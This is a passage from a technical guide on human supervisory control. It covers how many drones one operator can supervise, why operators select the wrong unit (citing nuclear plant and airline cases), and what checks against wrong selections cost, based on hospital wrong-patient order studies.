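The fan-out formula assumes that the drones are identical and independent, that their neglect times are known, and that one operator handles all requests in a single queue. Real drones are often not independent. If a storm affects six drones at once and each takes 15 seconds to reroute, the operator reaches the last one after 75 seconds, even if storms are rare. With a 60-second deadline, the operator can reroute only four in time. A command that pauses the whole fleet may help more than a faster way to reroute one drone.

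Neglect time is also hard to measure. It depends on what counts as acceptable performance, and it may end with a sudden engine failure or a slow drift in navigation that nobody notices at first. For highly automated drones, the average neglect time can be so long that the formula gives absurd answers, such as a fan-out of about 1,000 for a drone that needs ten minutes of help once a week. The practical limit then comes from simultaneous failures, or from how often the operator has to look at each drone to notice a problem.

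A single fan-out number doesn't work for a mixed fleet, but a designer can add up each drone's share of the operator's time, IT / (NT + IT). Suppose three survey drones each use a fifth of the operator's time, as before. An inspection drone that runs for 60 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help uses another two-fifths. Together, these four drones take up all of the operator's time, just as five survey drones would.

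Mixed fleets also lengthen queues, because short jobs wait behind long ones. When requests arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to the mean square of the job lengths. If half the jobs take 5 seconds and half take 25, waits are 44% longer than if every job took 15, even though the mean is the same. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) simulated this problem on a computer and checked the simulation against online experiments. In the simulation, differences in service time of more than 40% lengthened average waits.

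Fan-out also does not account for wrong-object selection, because the formula includes only time. An operator might have enough time for twelve drones and still click the wrong one, so this risk needs a separate test. Hospitals that limit how many patient records a clinician can have open are trying to control the same risk.

### What ASSURE found, and the US rules

ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), modelled much larger fleets in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). The models have one person supervising either up to 100 delivery drones that fly independently or a mixed team of up to 11 drones that light and monitor controlled fires along a ridge. The researchers had planned a study with human operators but dropped it to do more modelling, so all the results come from simulated supervisors.

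In 8,875 simulated runs of normal deliveries, workload depended most reliably on how many drones the operator was supervising and how many took off at once. Many of the effects were too small to matter in practice. The length of shifts and breaks had no significant effect.

These results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how workload grows with the number of drones. Their modelling tool originally added the same workload for every extra drone. They considered this unrealistic and replaced it with a logarithmic function based on visual search, in which each extra drone adds less than the one before. They had found no suitable workload data for fleets of more than about 10 to 15 drones to check the function against, so the model can't show that one person could safely supervise 100.

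The results for emergencies are more useful for planning. The researchers modelled a lost control link, a mid-air collision and an emergency in the airspace, but never two emergencies at once. Workload rose only slightly when the supervisor could immediately hand the affected drones to a second person who handled only unexpected events. It rose more when the supervisor handled a lost link or a collision alone. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, most of which the drone would handle itself. At that rate, 100 drones have about 14 events a day. A company that assigns 100 drones to each supervisor and relies on someone else to take the emergencies has to staff that second job too.

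In the model, the supervisor of the mixed team on the ridge was often overloaded with only four drones. Based on experience in the field, the researchers suspect that the model overstates the workload. Still, the large difference between the two cases suggests that a ratio from independent deliveries shouldn't be applied to drones that have to coordinate.

ASSURE also describes the US rule in force at the time, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations, which prohibits one person from operating several drones at once. The FAA has since proposed new rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. Companies would need operations supervisors for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes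 that pilots would no longer need a traditional airman certificate. According to *part 108 explained*, from the drone training company Pilot Institute, one flight coordinator could monitor several drones.

The final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent it for White House review on 10 July 2026, and its content was not yet public when *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) was published. It was still under review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), so anyone choosing a ratio should check the current rule and the terms of their own approval. The 80 to 100 drones in the Wing simulator study were an experimental target and don't establish how many a company may fly.

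### Setting a ratio

If regulators judge each proposal separately, a company will need evidence for the number it chooses. The following procedure combines the calculations above with a test:

1. Decide what counts as acceptable performance, and set a deadline for each kind of request. Also set the highest acceptable rates of wrong selections and missed alarms.
2. Measure neglect and interaction times with trained operators, using the real display. Record the long interactions as well as the average.
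3. Add up the share of the operator's time that each unit needs in the busiest hour. Choose a starting number that keeps the total below about 70%.
4. Find the largest number of units that one event, such as a storm or a lost radio link, could affect at once. Check whether the operator can deal with all of them before the deadline. If not, reduce the number, add a command for the whole group or arrange for a second person to help.
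5. Test the starting number, and one number on either side of it, in a full simulation. Measure waiting times, wrong selections and missed alarms.
6. Choose the largest number that meets every limit, and repeat the test whenever the automation, the display or the mix of units changes.

For the drones in the first example, step 3 gives three, because four would need 80% of the operator's time. Step 4 allows four if the deadline is sixty seconds. Three is the number to test first, along with two and four for comparison. The smallest number may not be the safest, since Cummings and Mitchell note that people can also lose awareness when they are bored. The same procedure could give a first number for software agents if someone could measure their neglect times.

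Once the system is in service, growing delays are an early sign that the operator has too many units. The queue should empty after a busy period. If the oldest unanswered request keeps getting older through the shift, the operator isn't catching up. Slower replies to routine messages are another sign, and the MIT researchers used reply times to measure an operator's spare capacity. Supervisors should also look for veto and approval requests that expire unopened.

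Overloaded operators may also start to ignore some of their units. In the MIT experiment, one operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Concentrating on a few drones worked better in that comparison, so a company should decide in advance which units an operator can safely park, but operators who regularly need to park units have too many.

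If drones wait while their operator is busy, reducing the number of drones should help. But if a drone waits while its operator is idle, the operator probably doesn't know that it needs help, and a clearer alert may be the better remedy.

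## Why operators select the wrong unit, and how to make units distinguishable

An operator with time to spare can still act on the wrong unit. In April 1983, Unit 3 of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida was at full power with auxiliary feedwater pump A out of service. The steam-driven auxiliary pumps keep water flowing to the steam generators if the normal supply fails. An operator meant to close valves in one set of steam lines but instead closed the valves supplying pumps B and C (Persinko and Ramey-Smith, 1986, *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*). Unit 3 had no working auxiliary feedwater pump for five days before anyone noticed.

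Operators did check the valves during those days, but at least one looked only at the locks. A lock prevents people from moving a valve, but it doesn't show whether the valve is open or shut. *Proposed Abnormal Occurrence* (Denton, 1983), a memo on the event, mentions checks twice a shift. Even with only two shifts a day, operators had about twenty chances to find the error.

Denton, who ran the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor regulation office, was objecting to a draft account of the event that called it "virtually impossible" to misidentify these valves but also gave personnel error as the main cause. The plant's owner had considered tampering before ruling it out. Equipment can look unmistakable to people who already know which valve is which.

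Turkey Point had another wrong-unit error that October, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984). Unit 3 was shutting down, and an operator had to lock shut two valves on its containment spray system, which cools the reactor building after an accident. He instead locked shut the matching valves on Unit 4, which was running. A second operator later found the Unit 3 valves open and closed them, unaware that the Unit 4 valves had been locked shut. Staff discovered the error more than 28 hours later, during a routine monthly test. The same keys fitted both units' locks, and the valves had identical tags.

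These errors are especially dangerous because people often work on equipment that is out of service or soon will be, so picking the wrong unit may disable the one still in use. At the Hatch plant in 1982, workers who were taking loop B of a cooling system out of service closed a valve on loop A, and the plant lost both. A fleet operator who means to shut down a faulty drone could likewise shut down the one covering for it.

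### What contributed to 35 errors

Persinko and Ramey-Smith studied 35 events for the NRC. In most of them, someone acted on the wrong reactor unit or the wrong train (a train is one of several duplicate sets of safety equipment). A few involved the wrong component on the right unit or train. The researchers visited ten plants, interviewed staff and walked through the events where they happened. They judged which factor contributed most to each error and which others made it worse.

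| Contributor | Main contributor | Secondary contributor | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Training or inexperience | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Procedures | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Physical stress, such as fatigue or heat | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Communications | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mind-set, such as expecting another job like the last | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Layout or equipment design | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rushing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
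| Drawings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interrupted work | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals add up to more than 35 because most errors had several contributing factors. Poor labelling included missing labels, inconsistent abbreviations and the same number on equipment in both units. At D. C. Cook, a plant in Michigan, some equipment was labelled only with its name in marker pen on duct tape. At LaSalle, in Illinois, staff didn't trust the labels on one set of equipment, so they ignored them.

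These counts don't show how much poor labels raise the error rate because the study, like the incident reports discussed earlier, has no count of opportunities for error. If operators did half their work on badly labelled equipment, about 17 or 18 of the 35 errors would have involved bad labels even if labels made no difference. That is close to the 19 that the researchers found. The researchers also chose which plants and events to examine, and they used professional judgement to decide what caused each error.

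The case for better labels therefore rests on what the investigators found at each site. Those findings are still more useful than the explanation in the NRC's 1984 notice, which attributed most such events to personnel misidentifying equipment and so only restated the error. Many plants responded similarly, by disciplining or counselling the people involved. An earlier NRC study, *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train* (1984), found that in most of its 27 events the plants took more practical steps, improving procedures, colour coding or the size of labels.

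Much of the work in these studies was done at valves, circuit breakers and electrical cabinets, so the results don't transfer directly to screens. An operator at a screen can't walk into the wrong room, but can reach another unit by moving a mouse a few millimetres. The student experiment with soft controls is a better guide to how often people select the wrong unit on a screen. It found about nine wrong selections per thousand operations.

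According to the NRC's *Issue 102*, the agency considered requiring better labels but closed the matter in 1988 without new requirements, relying on inspections and the industry's own reviews.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

A pilot dealing with an engine failure can select the wrong engine even when there are only two. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. According to Trimble (1990), *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, the crew felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer answered, "It's the le ... it's the right one." The commander told him to throttle it back, without naming an engine, and the first officer closed the right engine's throttle.

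The right engine had been running normally, but the shuddering stopped as the crew closed its throttle. This persuaded them that they had chosen correctly, and they shut that engine down. During the approach to East Midlands Airport, the damaged left engine lost most of its power. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, and 47 passengers died.

This misdiagnosis was a mistake, not a slip, in the terms used earlier. The first officer closed the throttle of the engine he had named, so better throttle labels would not have helped. Trimble could not establish why he named that engine. The readings may have been hard to interpret, or he may have looked during a six-second lull in the left engine's fluctuations. The commander thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and his understanding of the air conditioning led him to suspect the right engine. Three cabin attendants and many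 passengers had seen signs of fire from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots.

The crash of TransAsia flight 235 in Taipei on 4 February 2015 is harder to classify. Soon after take-off, the right engine's propeller feathered automatically, turning its blades edge-on so they produced no thrust. The pilot flying shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015), and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

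The pilot website Code7700 quotes the crew's exchange from the Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016). The pilot flying said he was pulling back "number one", the left engine, and reduced its power. When his colleague then confirmed a flameout in number two, he answered "okay" but left the number one lever where it was. The South China Morning Post reports that he said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," eight seconds before the crash.

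He named the engine whose lever he moved, so he probably didn't reach for one lever and grab the other. He may have misdiagnosed the failure and believed that the left engine had failed. Or he may have known that it was the right engine but named the left one under pressure, a slip made before his hand moved. According to FlightGlobal's summary, the final report attributes the action to the crew not carrying out the procedures for identifying the failure. Anyone adding Jeju Air 2216, which crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, to these two cases should take the engine sequence from the investigators' findings, not from press accounts.

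A display can reduce misdiagnosis by linking the evidence of a fault to the controls for the faulty unit. In the drone example, clicking drone 4's battery warning should select drone 4, so that the operator doesn't have to read a number in one window and find it in another. This recommendation is a design judgement that neither crash report tested. The link helps only if the alert is attached to the right drone. If drone 7 reports a near miss because drone 1 has drifted off course, the display should let the operator select either drone from the alert.

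### Similar call signs

The TransAsia pilots used two different engine numbers within seconds, and neither challenged the other. Air traffic controllers face a similar problem whenever they select an aircraft by speaking its call sign, usually an airline name and a flight number. If flights 417 and 471 of the same airline are on one frequency, their call signs differ only in the order of the last two digits.

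Either the controller or the crew can confuse two call signs. A controller who means 417 may say 471, or may say 417 correctly and have the crew of 471 respond and turn their aircraft. Pilots read instructions back with their call sign so that the controller can catch these errors, but a controller who expects to hear 417 may mishear 471 as 417.

Drone operators who give voice commands could have the same trouble if speech recognition software confuses two names, so names should sound different as well as look different. This recommendation is inferred from how the confusion arises. Measuring how many errors it prevents would require a test with the actual names, voices and background noise.

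### Selecting among moving symbols

On a map, the operator also has to choose among symbols that move, overlap and change places. In *User Interface Design and Evaluation of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console*, Miller (1993) tested new displays for US Navy operators who identify the radars of nearby ships, aircraft and missiles. The operator selects a symbol, compares its radar signal with a library of known signals, and enters an identification number.

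Miller counted designation errors, in which the operator gave a real radar source the wrong identification number, and "dummy" errors, in which the operator selected a symbol that was not on their list. Only the dummy errors resemble wrong-object selection, because an operator who made a designation error may have selected the right symbol and misidentified it.

The existing console showed the direction of each source but not its distance, and sorted the symbols into three rings by type, so two hostile ships in the same direction would appear in almost the same place, however far apart they were. Miller's first experiment compared this layout with a map that showed distance. It also compared colour with monochrome, and pictorial icons with abstract shapes. Showing distance improved performance by 60%, colour by 17% and the icons by 15%.

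These figures combine speed with errors, so they don't mean 60% fewer wrong selections. They also don't show whether colour works better than shape, because the colour test compared colour with no colour, while the icon test compared two sets of shapes. In simple search tasks, people generally find a symbol faster by its colour than by its shape, but finding a type of symbol quickly is different from choosing the right drone among several of that type.

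In a second experiment, people made fewer errors when they worked directly on screen objects than when they used command keys, and they were no slower. With both new interfaces, operators processed twice as many radar sources as with the existing design, and one type of error disappeared. But the new interfaces also had a searchable library, more colour and several other changes, so the improvement over the old design can't be credited to any one change.

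Identifying the right symbol can be difficult even when it has a clear label. In *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to find the one hostile ship among three, six or nine numbered ships moving around their own. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship or copied its movements from a distance. Participants could make up to 35 moves to see how the other ships reacted before choosing. They picked the right ship only 53% of the time.

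Adding ships made no significant difference to accuracy after the researchers subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing. But participants took longer, averaging 15.3 moves with three ships and 19.8 with nine. They may have kept up their accuracy partly by taking more time, which a drone operator with a sixty-second warning can't always do. Three ships may also have already overloaded their memory, as Patton and colleagues suggest, so that adding more did little further harm.

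Operators couldn't tell from the ships' numbers which one was hostile, so the experiment tested how well they identified the hostile ship, not how accurately they clicked. Better names can't make the hostile ship easier to identify, but software that marks the ships most likely to be hostile might. In earlier work by the same group, showing each ship's recent path improved performance slightly.

Names do help when the operator already knows which unit to select, because the operator doesn't have to track a moving symbol. Patton and colleagues cite many experiments in which people had to follow identical objects by eye. Accuracy depended on the number of objects, how close together they came and how fast they moved. If drones 1 and 7 cross on the map and both carry a readable name, the operator can look away and find drone 7 again. Where the symbols overlap, the display should separate the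 labels or show a short list of the drones under the pointer, so the operator doesn't have to guess which one is on top.

### Choosing names, positions and codes

Each unit needs a unique name, used consistently on the map, in lists, in alerts and in written instructions. The evidence for this is the 19 labelling events and the October error at Turkey Point, where the units' valves had identical tags and the operator could not tell them apart. Some plants that Persinko and Ramey-Smith visited had begun to standardise names. Salem, in New Jersey, had a computer system that printed worksheets and equipment tags to match the labels in the plant. Persinko and Ramey-Smith did not measure whether errors fell afterwards.

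For twelve drones, short words or letters that look and sound different are better than "Drone 1" to "Drone 12". The digits 1 and 7 look alike on many screens, and "Drone 1" is the start of "Drone 10", "Drone 11" and "Drone 12". A larger fleet can use numbers from 100 to 999 whose digits add up to a multiple of ten, such as 118, 127 and 136. There are 90 of these numbers, and any two differ in at least two digits, so misreading or mistyping a single digit gives a number that no drone has. Swapping digits can still turn 127 into 172, so the fleet shouldn't use both.

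Fixed positions let the operator learn where each unit is. Miller's results support showing units at their actual locations, but they don't show that fixed positions in a list reduce wrong selections. Layout or equipment design contributed to six of the 35 nuclear events. In a separate set of events, Persinko and Ramey-Smith's only note on a wrong switch at the Calvert Cliffs plant is "mirror image". An operator who learns a control's place on one panel will reach for the wrong place on a reversed copy. Panels for different drones should therefore have the same layout, and the drones should stay in the same order.

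Many displays instead sort units by urgency, which helps the operator notice problems. But if drone 4's warning moves it to the top of the list just as the operator clicks drone 7, the click may land on another drone. It is safer to keep the list in a fixed order and highlight the urgent row, or to show urgent items in a separate list that never moves while the pointer is over it. This too is a design judgement, but it would be easy to test by moving a row just before some clicks and counting the errors.

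Redundant coding means giving the same information in more than one way, so that an operator who misses one cue may catch another. After the October error, Turkey Point colour-coded the locks for its two units and gave them different keys. Unlike labels, which operators can fail to read, the new keys stopped operators from opening the wrong unit's lock. By 1986 the plant was also adding coloured stripes to walls and equipment. No before-and-after count of errors shows how much the colours helped.

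Colour can distinguish two reactor units more easily than twelve drones, because some operators can't tell certain colours apart and a display often needs red and amber for warnings. Three colours and four shapes give each of the twelve drones a different combination, but each shares its colour with three others and its shape with two, so only six differ from it in both. Drones that work close together should differ in both, and each still needs its name, since neither the colour nor the shape alone identifies it.

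The operator's instructions should name the unit too. Procedures contributed to 13 of the 35 events. Persinko and Ramey-Smith found that people using a procedure written for several units often followed the steps for the wrong one. At the McGuire plant in North Carolina, a single procedure covered eight inverters (devices that supply electrical power) across both reactors. Other plants made staff copy out valve or switch numbers each time, and some copied the wrong ones. After an error, plants often split the procedure involved into separate versions but did not change their other combined procedures.

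A drone checklist can avoid both problems if the software fills in the selected drone's name at every step, for example "Choose a landing site for Heron". Generating each version from one template also keeps the versions consistent when someone changes a step. But the names must not change if the operator selects another drone halfway through, or the remaining steps will go to the wrong drone while still looking correct.

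Units next to each other in a list should be as different as possible. This advice rests on expert judgement and on cases such as the operator who closed circuit breaker B instead of the identical breaker A beside it. An alphabetical list puts similar names together, such as Heron-1 and Heron-2. Where operators need related drones together, a heading or a gap between groups may be a reasonable compromise. Designers can also list a drone in flight next to one on the ground, because a landing command meant for the flying drone would have no effect if sent to the grounded one by mistake.

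Names and markings also need upkeep. After another wrong-unit error at Turkey Point, reported in 1985, Persinko and Ramey-Smith noted that workers had removed the room markings to install fire doors. Drone fleets change more often than reactor buildings. If Heron lands with a bad battery and a spare takes over its route, the spare should fly under its own name. Otherwise, an operator who remembers Heron's bad battery may send the healthy spare home.

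## Checks that catch a wrong selection before it takes effect

Operators will sometimes click the wrong drone even when every drone has a distinct name. A check, such as a box where the operator confirms the drone's name, can catch the error before the command takes effect. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from hospitals, where researchers search millions of logged orders for ones that a clinician cancelled and promptly placed for another patient. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, cite a mix-up in which a man lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient awaiting surgery.

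### Confirming or re-entering the identity

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, compared two checks in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and clicked once to confirm, while a third had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before reaching the order screen.

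The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). An odds ratio is the odds of an event with the check divided by the odds without it. Because these events are rare, it nearly equals the ratio of the two error rates.

The effect on real errors may be larger, because only about 76% of these events are real wrong-patient orders and the rest are coincidences. If neither check changes the number of coincidences, the odds ratio for real errors is about 0.79 for the click and 0.47 for re-entry. But either check would look more effective than it is if it made clinicians less likely to notice and cancel their remaining errors.

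Re-entry takes longer than a click. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that it took 6.6 seconds in the 2013 trial. The paper also describes an eight-week project in which another emergency department introduced re-entry and recorded 35% fewer wrong-patient events. The time per re-entry there fell from 6.2 to 4.0 seconds. Clinicians may have become quicker at the check or started to do it less carefully.

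As a compromise, five emergency departments in New York City used a confirmation box that clinicians could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. That works out at about 3.2 seconds per order. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the 30% reduction is less certain than the results of the randomised trial.

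Operators get into the habit of clicking "yes" in a confirmation box because the answer is nearly always yes. If one selection in a thousand is wrong, "yes" is correct the other 999 times. Approval prompts from software agents can create the same habit. A prompt that appears only when something looks wrong is more likely to catch a mistake. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes alerts that appeared only when a prescription for a blood thinner seemed to conflict with clear guidelines. Doctors changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts. Those alerts concerned the choice of drug, but a drone display could likewise show a prompt only when, for example, the operator sends a fully charged drone to an emergency landing site.

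Re-entry is harder to do without thinking, but clinicians can still bypass it. In the eight-week project, the re-entry box covered only about three-quarters of the screen, so a clinician who had opened the wrong record could copy the initials and birth year from its header and pass the check. A drone display should therefore hide the selected drone's name during re-entry, and the operator should take the name from the original request. Even then, re-entry mainly catches slips, where the operator selects a different drone from the one intended, rather than mistakes, where the operator intends to select the wrong drone.

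### Limiting how many records are open

Clinicians often keep several patients' records open and switch between them. Weatherford and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they had switched records to deal with an interruption, then stayed in the wrong one and placed orders there. The SAFER guides, the US government's recommendations for safe electronic health records, therefore advised in 2016 limiting clinicians to one open record at a time. This advice was based on expert opinion and qualitative research.

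Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly limited 3,356 clinicians at a New York health system to either one open record or four. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those allowed four (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.90 to 1.20). The one-record limit made no significant difference in emergency departments, on inpatient wards or in outpatient clinics.

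Despite this result, having several records open could still increase the risk of error. Clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so most sessions were alike in both groups. At the edge of the 95% interval, the limit would reduce errors by 10%. If all of that reduction came from the remaining 33.8% of sessions, and the sessions were otherwise similar, having several records open would raise the risk of error by about a third, an increase the trial can't rule out. The trial provides much clearer evidence on whether a hospital should impose the limit, since doing so had no detectable benefit.

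Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians also got around limits on open records by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The 2024 revision of the guides dropped the recommendation, citing the trial and several non-randomised studies. A clinician limited to one open record still has the same patients and interruptions, and has to close one record and find another each time they switch patients. The advice had seemed reasonable because it addressed a cause that clinicians themselves had described.

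The error rate varied much more between settings than between the two groups, from about 8 per 100,000 sessions in outpatient clinics to 160 in emergency departments and 185 on inpatient wards. *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency that funded the trial, links the higher rates to differences in workflow and in the number of patients a clinician handles at once, noting that outpatient doctors may care for one patient at a time. The settings differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a drone company should look at how many drones it assigns to each operator before it limits how many control panels the operator can open.

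### Showing a picture

A photograph at the top of the patient's record requires no click and doesn't interrupt anyone. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2,558,746 orders from a Boston emergency department. They found 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. The odds ratio was 0.72 before adjustment for differences between the patients, clinicians and orders, and 0.57 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.61) after.

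Patients were not randomly assigned to have photographs, and the sickest were less likely to have one. Clinicians also placed fewer wrong-patient orders for the sickest patients, so adjusting for severity should make photographs look slightly more effective. Based on the published share of visits at each level of severity, the adjustment would move the odds ratio from 0.72 to about 0.69. The other published differences between the groups also look too small to explain a ratio of 0.57, a 43% reduction. When the researchers counted ordering sessions instead of single orders, the ratio was 0.65 both before and after adjustment, and for all orders in the hospital it was 0.77. A reduction of a quarter to a third is therefore a safer planning figure than 43%.

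In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found a similar association in three children's hospitals. Across 3,414,770 ordering sessions, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.60 (0.48 to 0.75). Intensive care patients had about twice the odds of a wrong-patient order but were much less likely to have a photograph. The hospitals didn't photograph babies under six months, so the study can't show whether photographs help with patients who look alike.

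Trends over time don't show how much of the benefit came from the photographs. In the children's hospitals, the overall rate fell by 24% after staff began taking photographs at every planned location. But probably less than a third of sessions in that period had a photograph, which would explain only about half of the fall. In Boston, the growing share of orders with photographs should have lowered the department's rate by about 14 events per 100,000 over a year, but the fitted trend fell by only about 2, unless the paper misstates its units.

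A randomised trial avoids this problem. Columbia University's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, the registry entry for trial NCT03626766, lists the trial as completed with 10,426 participants. In the main part of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the top of the record, a photograph in a confirmation alert, or photographs in both places.

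AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that showing photographs in a banner, an alert, or both significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked as well as the alert, and adding the alert to the banner brought a small further reduction that was not statistically significant. AHRQ's summary supports using photographs but doesn't give error rates or odds ratios, so it doesn't show how much they help.

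The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and expected to spend about $1,000 a year on maintenance and replacements. Staff also needed time to take the photographs. At the start of the randomised trial, only about 40% of patients had a photograph, and raising that share took three months of work. Clinicians may also stop looking at the photograph because the banner that shows it is always there.

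Photographs help catch wrong selections partly because people are good at recognising familiar faces, but this doesn't help an operator tell twelve identical drones apart. A drone display could instead show the selected drone's name in large letters beside its live camera view. Seeing a reservoir would warn an operator who expected a car park, but the views from two drones over the same field might look the same.

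### Scanning a code or asking a second person

A nurse can scan a barcode on a patient's wristband before giving a drug or taking blood. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis of "wrong blood in tube" errors, in which a sample carries one patient's name but contains another's blood. Facilities with electronic identification had less than a third the error rate of facilities that checked by hand. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, so scanning might not account for the whole difference.

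Scanning a patient's wristband takes time and isn't possible when the equipment fails. Staff can also scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, and the software will accept the code even though nobody has checked the patient. Some hospitals prevent this by keeping the medication cart locked until the patient's palm is scanned, which requires the patient to be present. Privacy laws can restrict biometric scans, and some types work less well for some groups. Facial recognition, for example, may be less accurate for Black patients.

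Before changing a drone's battery, a technician can scan a code on its body to confirm that it's the right drone. A remote operator can't do this, but if the request to reroute drone 7 arrives as a digital message, software can compare the drone named in the message with the one the operator selected. This check takes no operator time unless the two differ, but it won't help if the request names the wrong drone.

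A second person can check selections that software can't. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry* describes an Iranian hospital where a nurse checked and countersigned every electronic order a resident doctor entered, partly to catch wrong choices from drop-down menus. The study was about dosing errors, so it doesn't show how many wrong selections the nurses caught.

The benefit depends on whether the second person really checks. Suppose a careful checker misses one wrong selection in ten. If the checker signs half the requests without looking, the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 55%. Staff at Turkey Point checked the locks but not the valve positions, which shows how a check can become routine. The operator may also take less care, knowing that someone else will look.

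The checker should read the original request and name the right drone before seeing which one the operator selected, because asking "Is drone 1 correct?" invites agreement. A separate reading gives the checker a chance to catch a mistake as well as a slip, although both people may misread the same confusing map.

### Undoing a wrong selection

Undo lets an operator reverse a wrong command without having to confirm every command first. Hospitals already depend on something like it when clinicians cancel orders placed for the wrong patient. Clinicians often have time to cancel because an order usually waits for a nurse, pharmacist or technician to act on it. A drone operator may have less time, since the drone may start to turn immediately.

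A display can create a similar delay by holding a command for a few seconds before sending it. For a drone with a sixty-second warning, a ten-second hold uses a sixth of the available time. The hold helps only if the operator notices the error, so the display should name the drone next to where the operator just clicked, with a message such as "Heron will land in 10 seconds". If that message appears after every command, operators may stop reading it.

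Each drone should also have its own undo button. Suppose an operator tells Heron to land, reroutes another drone, and then realises that Heron was the wrong choice. A general "undo last command" button would cancel the reroute and leave Heron landing. Undoing a command may also require more than returning the drone to its old route, because another aircraft may have moved into that airspace.

### What the checks would cost at 10,000 selections a day

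Suppose a control centre's operators make 10,000 selections a day and 100 in every 100,000 are wrong, which gives ten wrong selections a day. The table applies each check to every selection. Applying hospital effect sizes to a drone display is an assumption, and so are the entries marked "assumed".

| Check | Effect and time used | Errors prevented or reversed per day | Staff time per day | Time per error |
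|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click confirmation | Odds ratio 0.84; 1 second assumed | 1.6 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Confirmation with a forced delay | 30% fewer errors; 3.2 seconds | 3.0 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Re-entering the name | Odds ratio 0.60; 6.6 seconds | 4.0 | 18.3 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Limit of one open panel | Odds ratio 1.03 | None | Not measured | – |
| Picture in the banner | Odds ratio 0.72; no added time assumed | 2.8 | None per selection | – |
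| Scanning a code | Two-thirds fewer errors; 5 seconds assumed | 6.7 | 13.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Second person | Half caught, 30 seconds each, both assumed | 5.0 | 83 hours | 17 hours |
| Undo | Half noticed in time, 10 seconds per use, both assumed | 5.0 | Less than a minute | 10 seconds |

The single click seems to take little time, but its benefit is uncertain. The trial's 95% interval implies that it would prevent between 0.2 and 2.8 errors a day, which works out to between 14 hours and 1 hour per error prevented. Replacing the click with re-entry would prevent another 2.4 errors a day and take another 15.6 hours, or 6.5 hours for each additional error prevented.

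The time spent per prevented error also depends on how often operators select the wrong unit. If only 10 selections in 100,000 were wrong, the prompts would take just as long but prevent a tenth as many errors, and re-entry would take 46 hours for each error prevented. A centre should therefore measure its own error rate before adding a prompt to every selection.

The benefits of several checks don't simply add up. A picture and a confirmation alert may catch many of the same errors. In the randomised photograph trial, using both was not significantly better than using the banner alone.

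The hospital results might not transfer to drone operators. A clinician who knows a patient can recognise a wrong name or face more easily than an operator can recognise one of twelve similar drones. Clinicians also often place several orders after a single identity check, while an operator may change drones with every command. With a sixty-second deadline, re-entry takes about a tenth of the time, so it could cause a missed alarm while preventing a wrong selection.

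### Matching the check to the action

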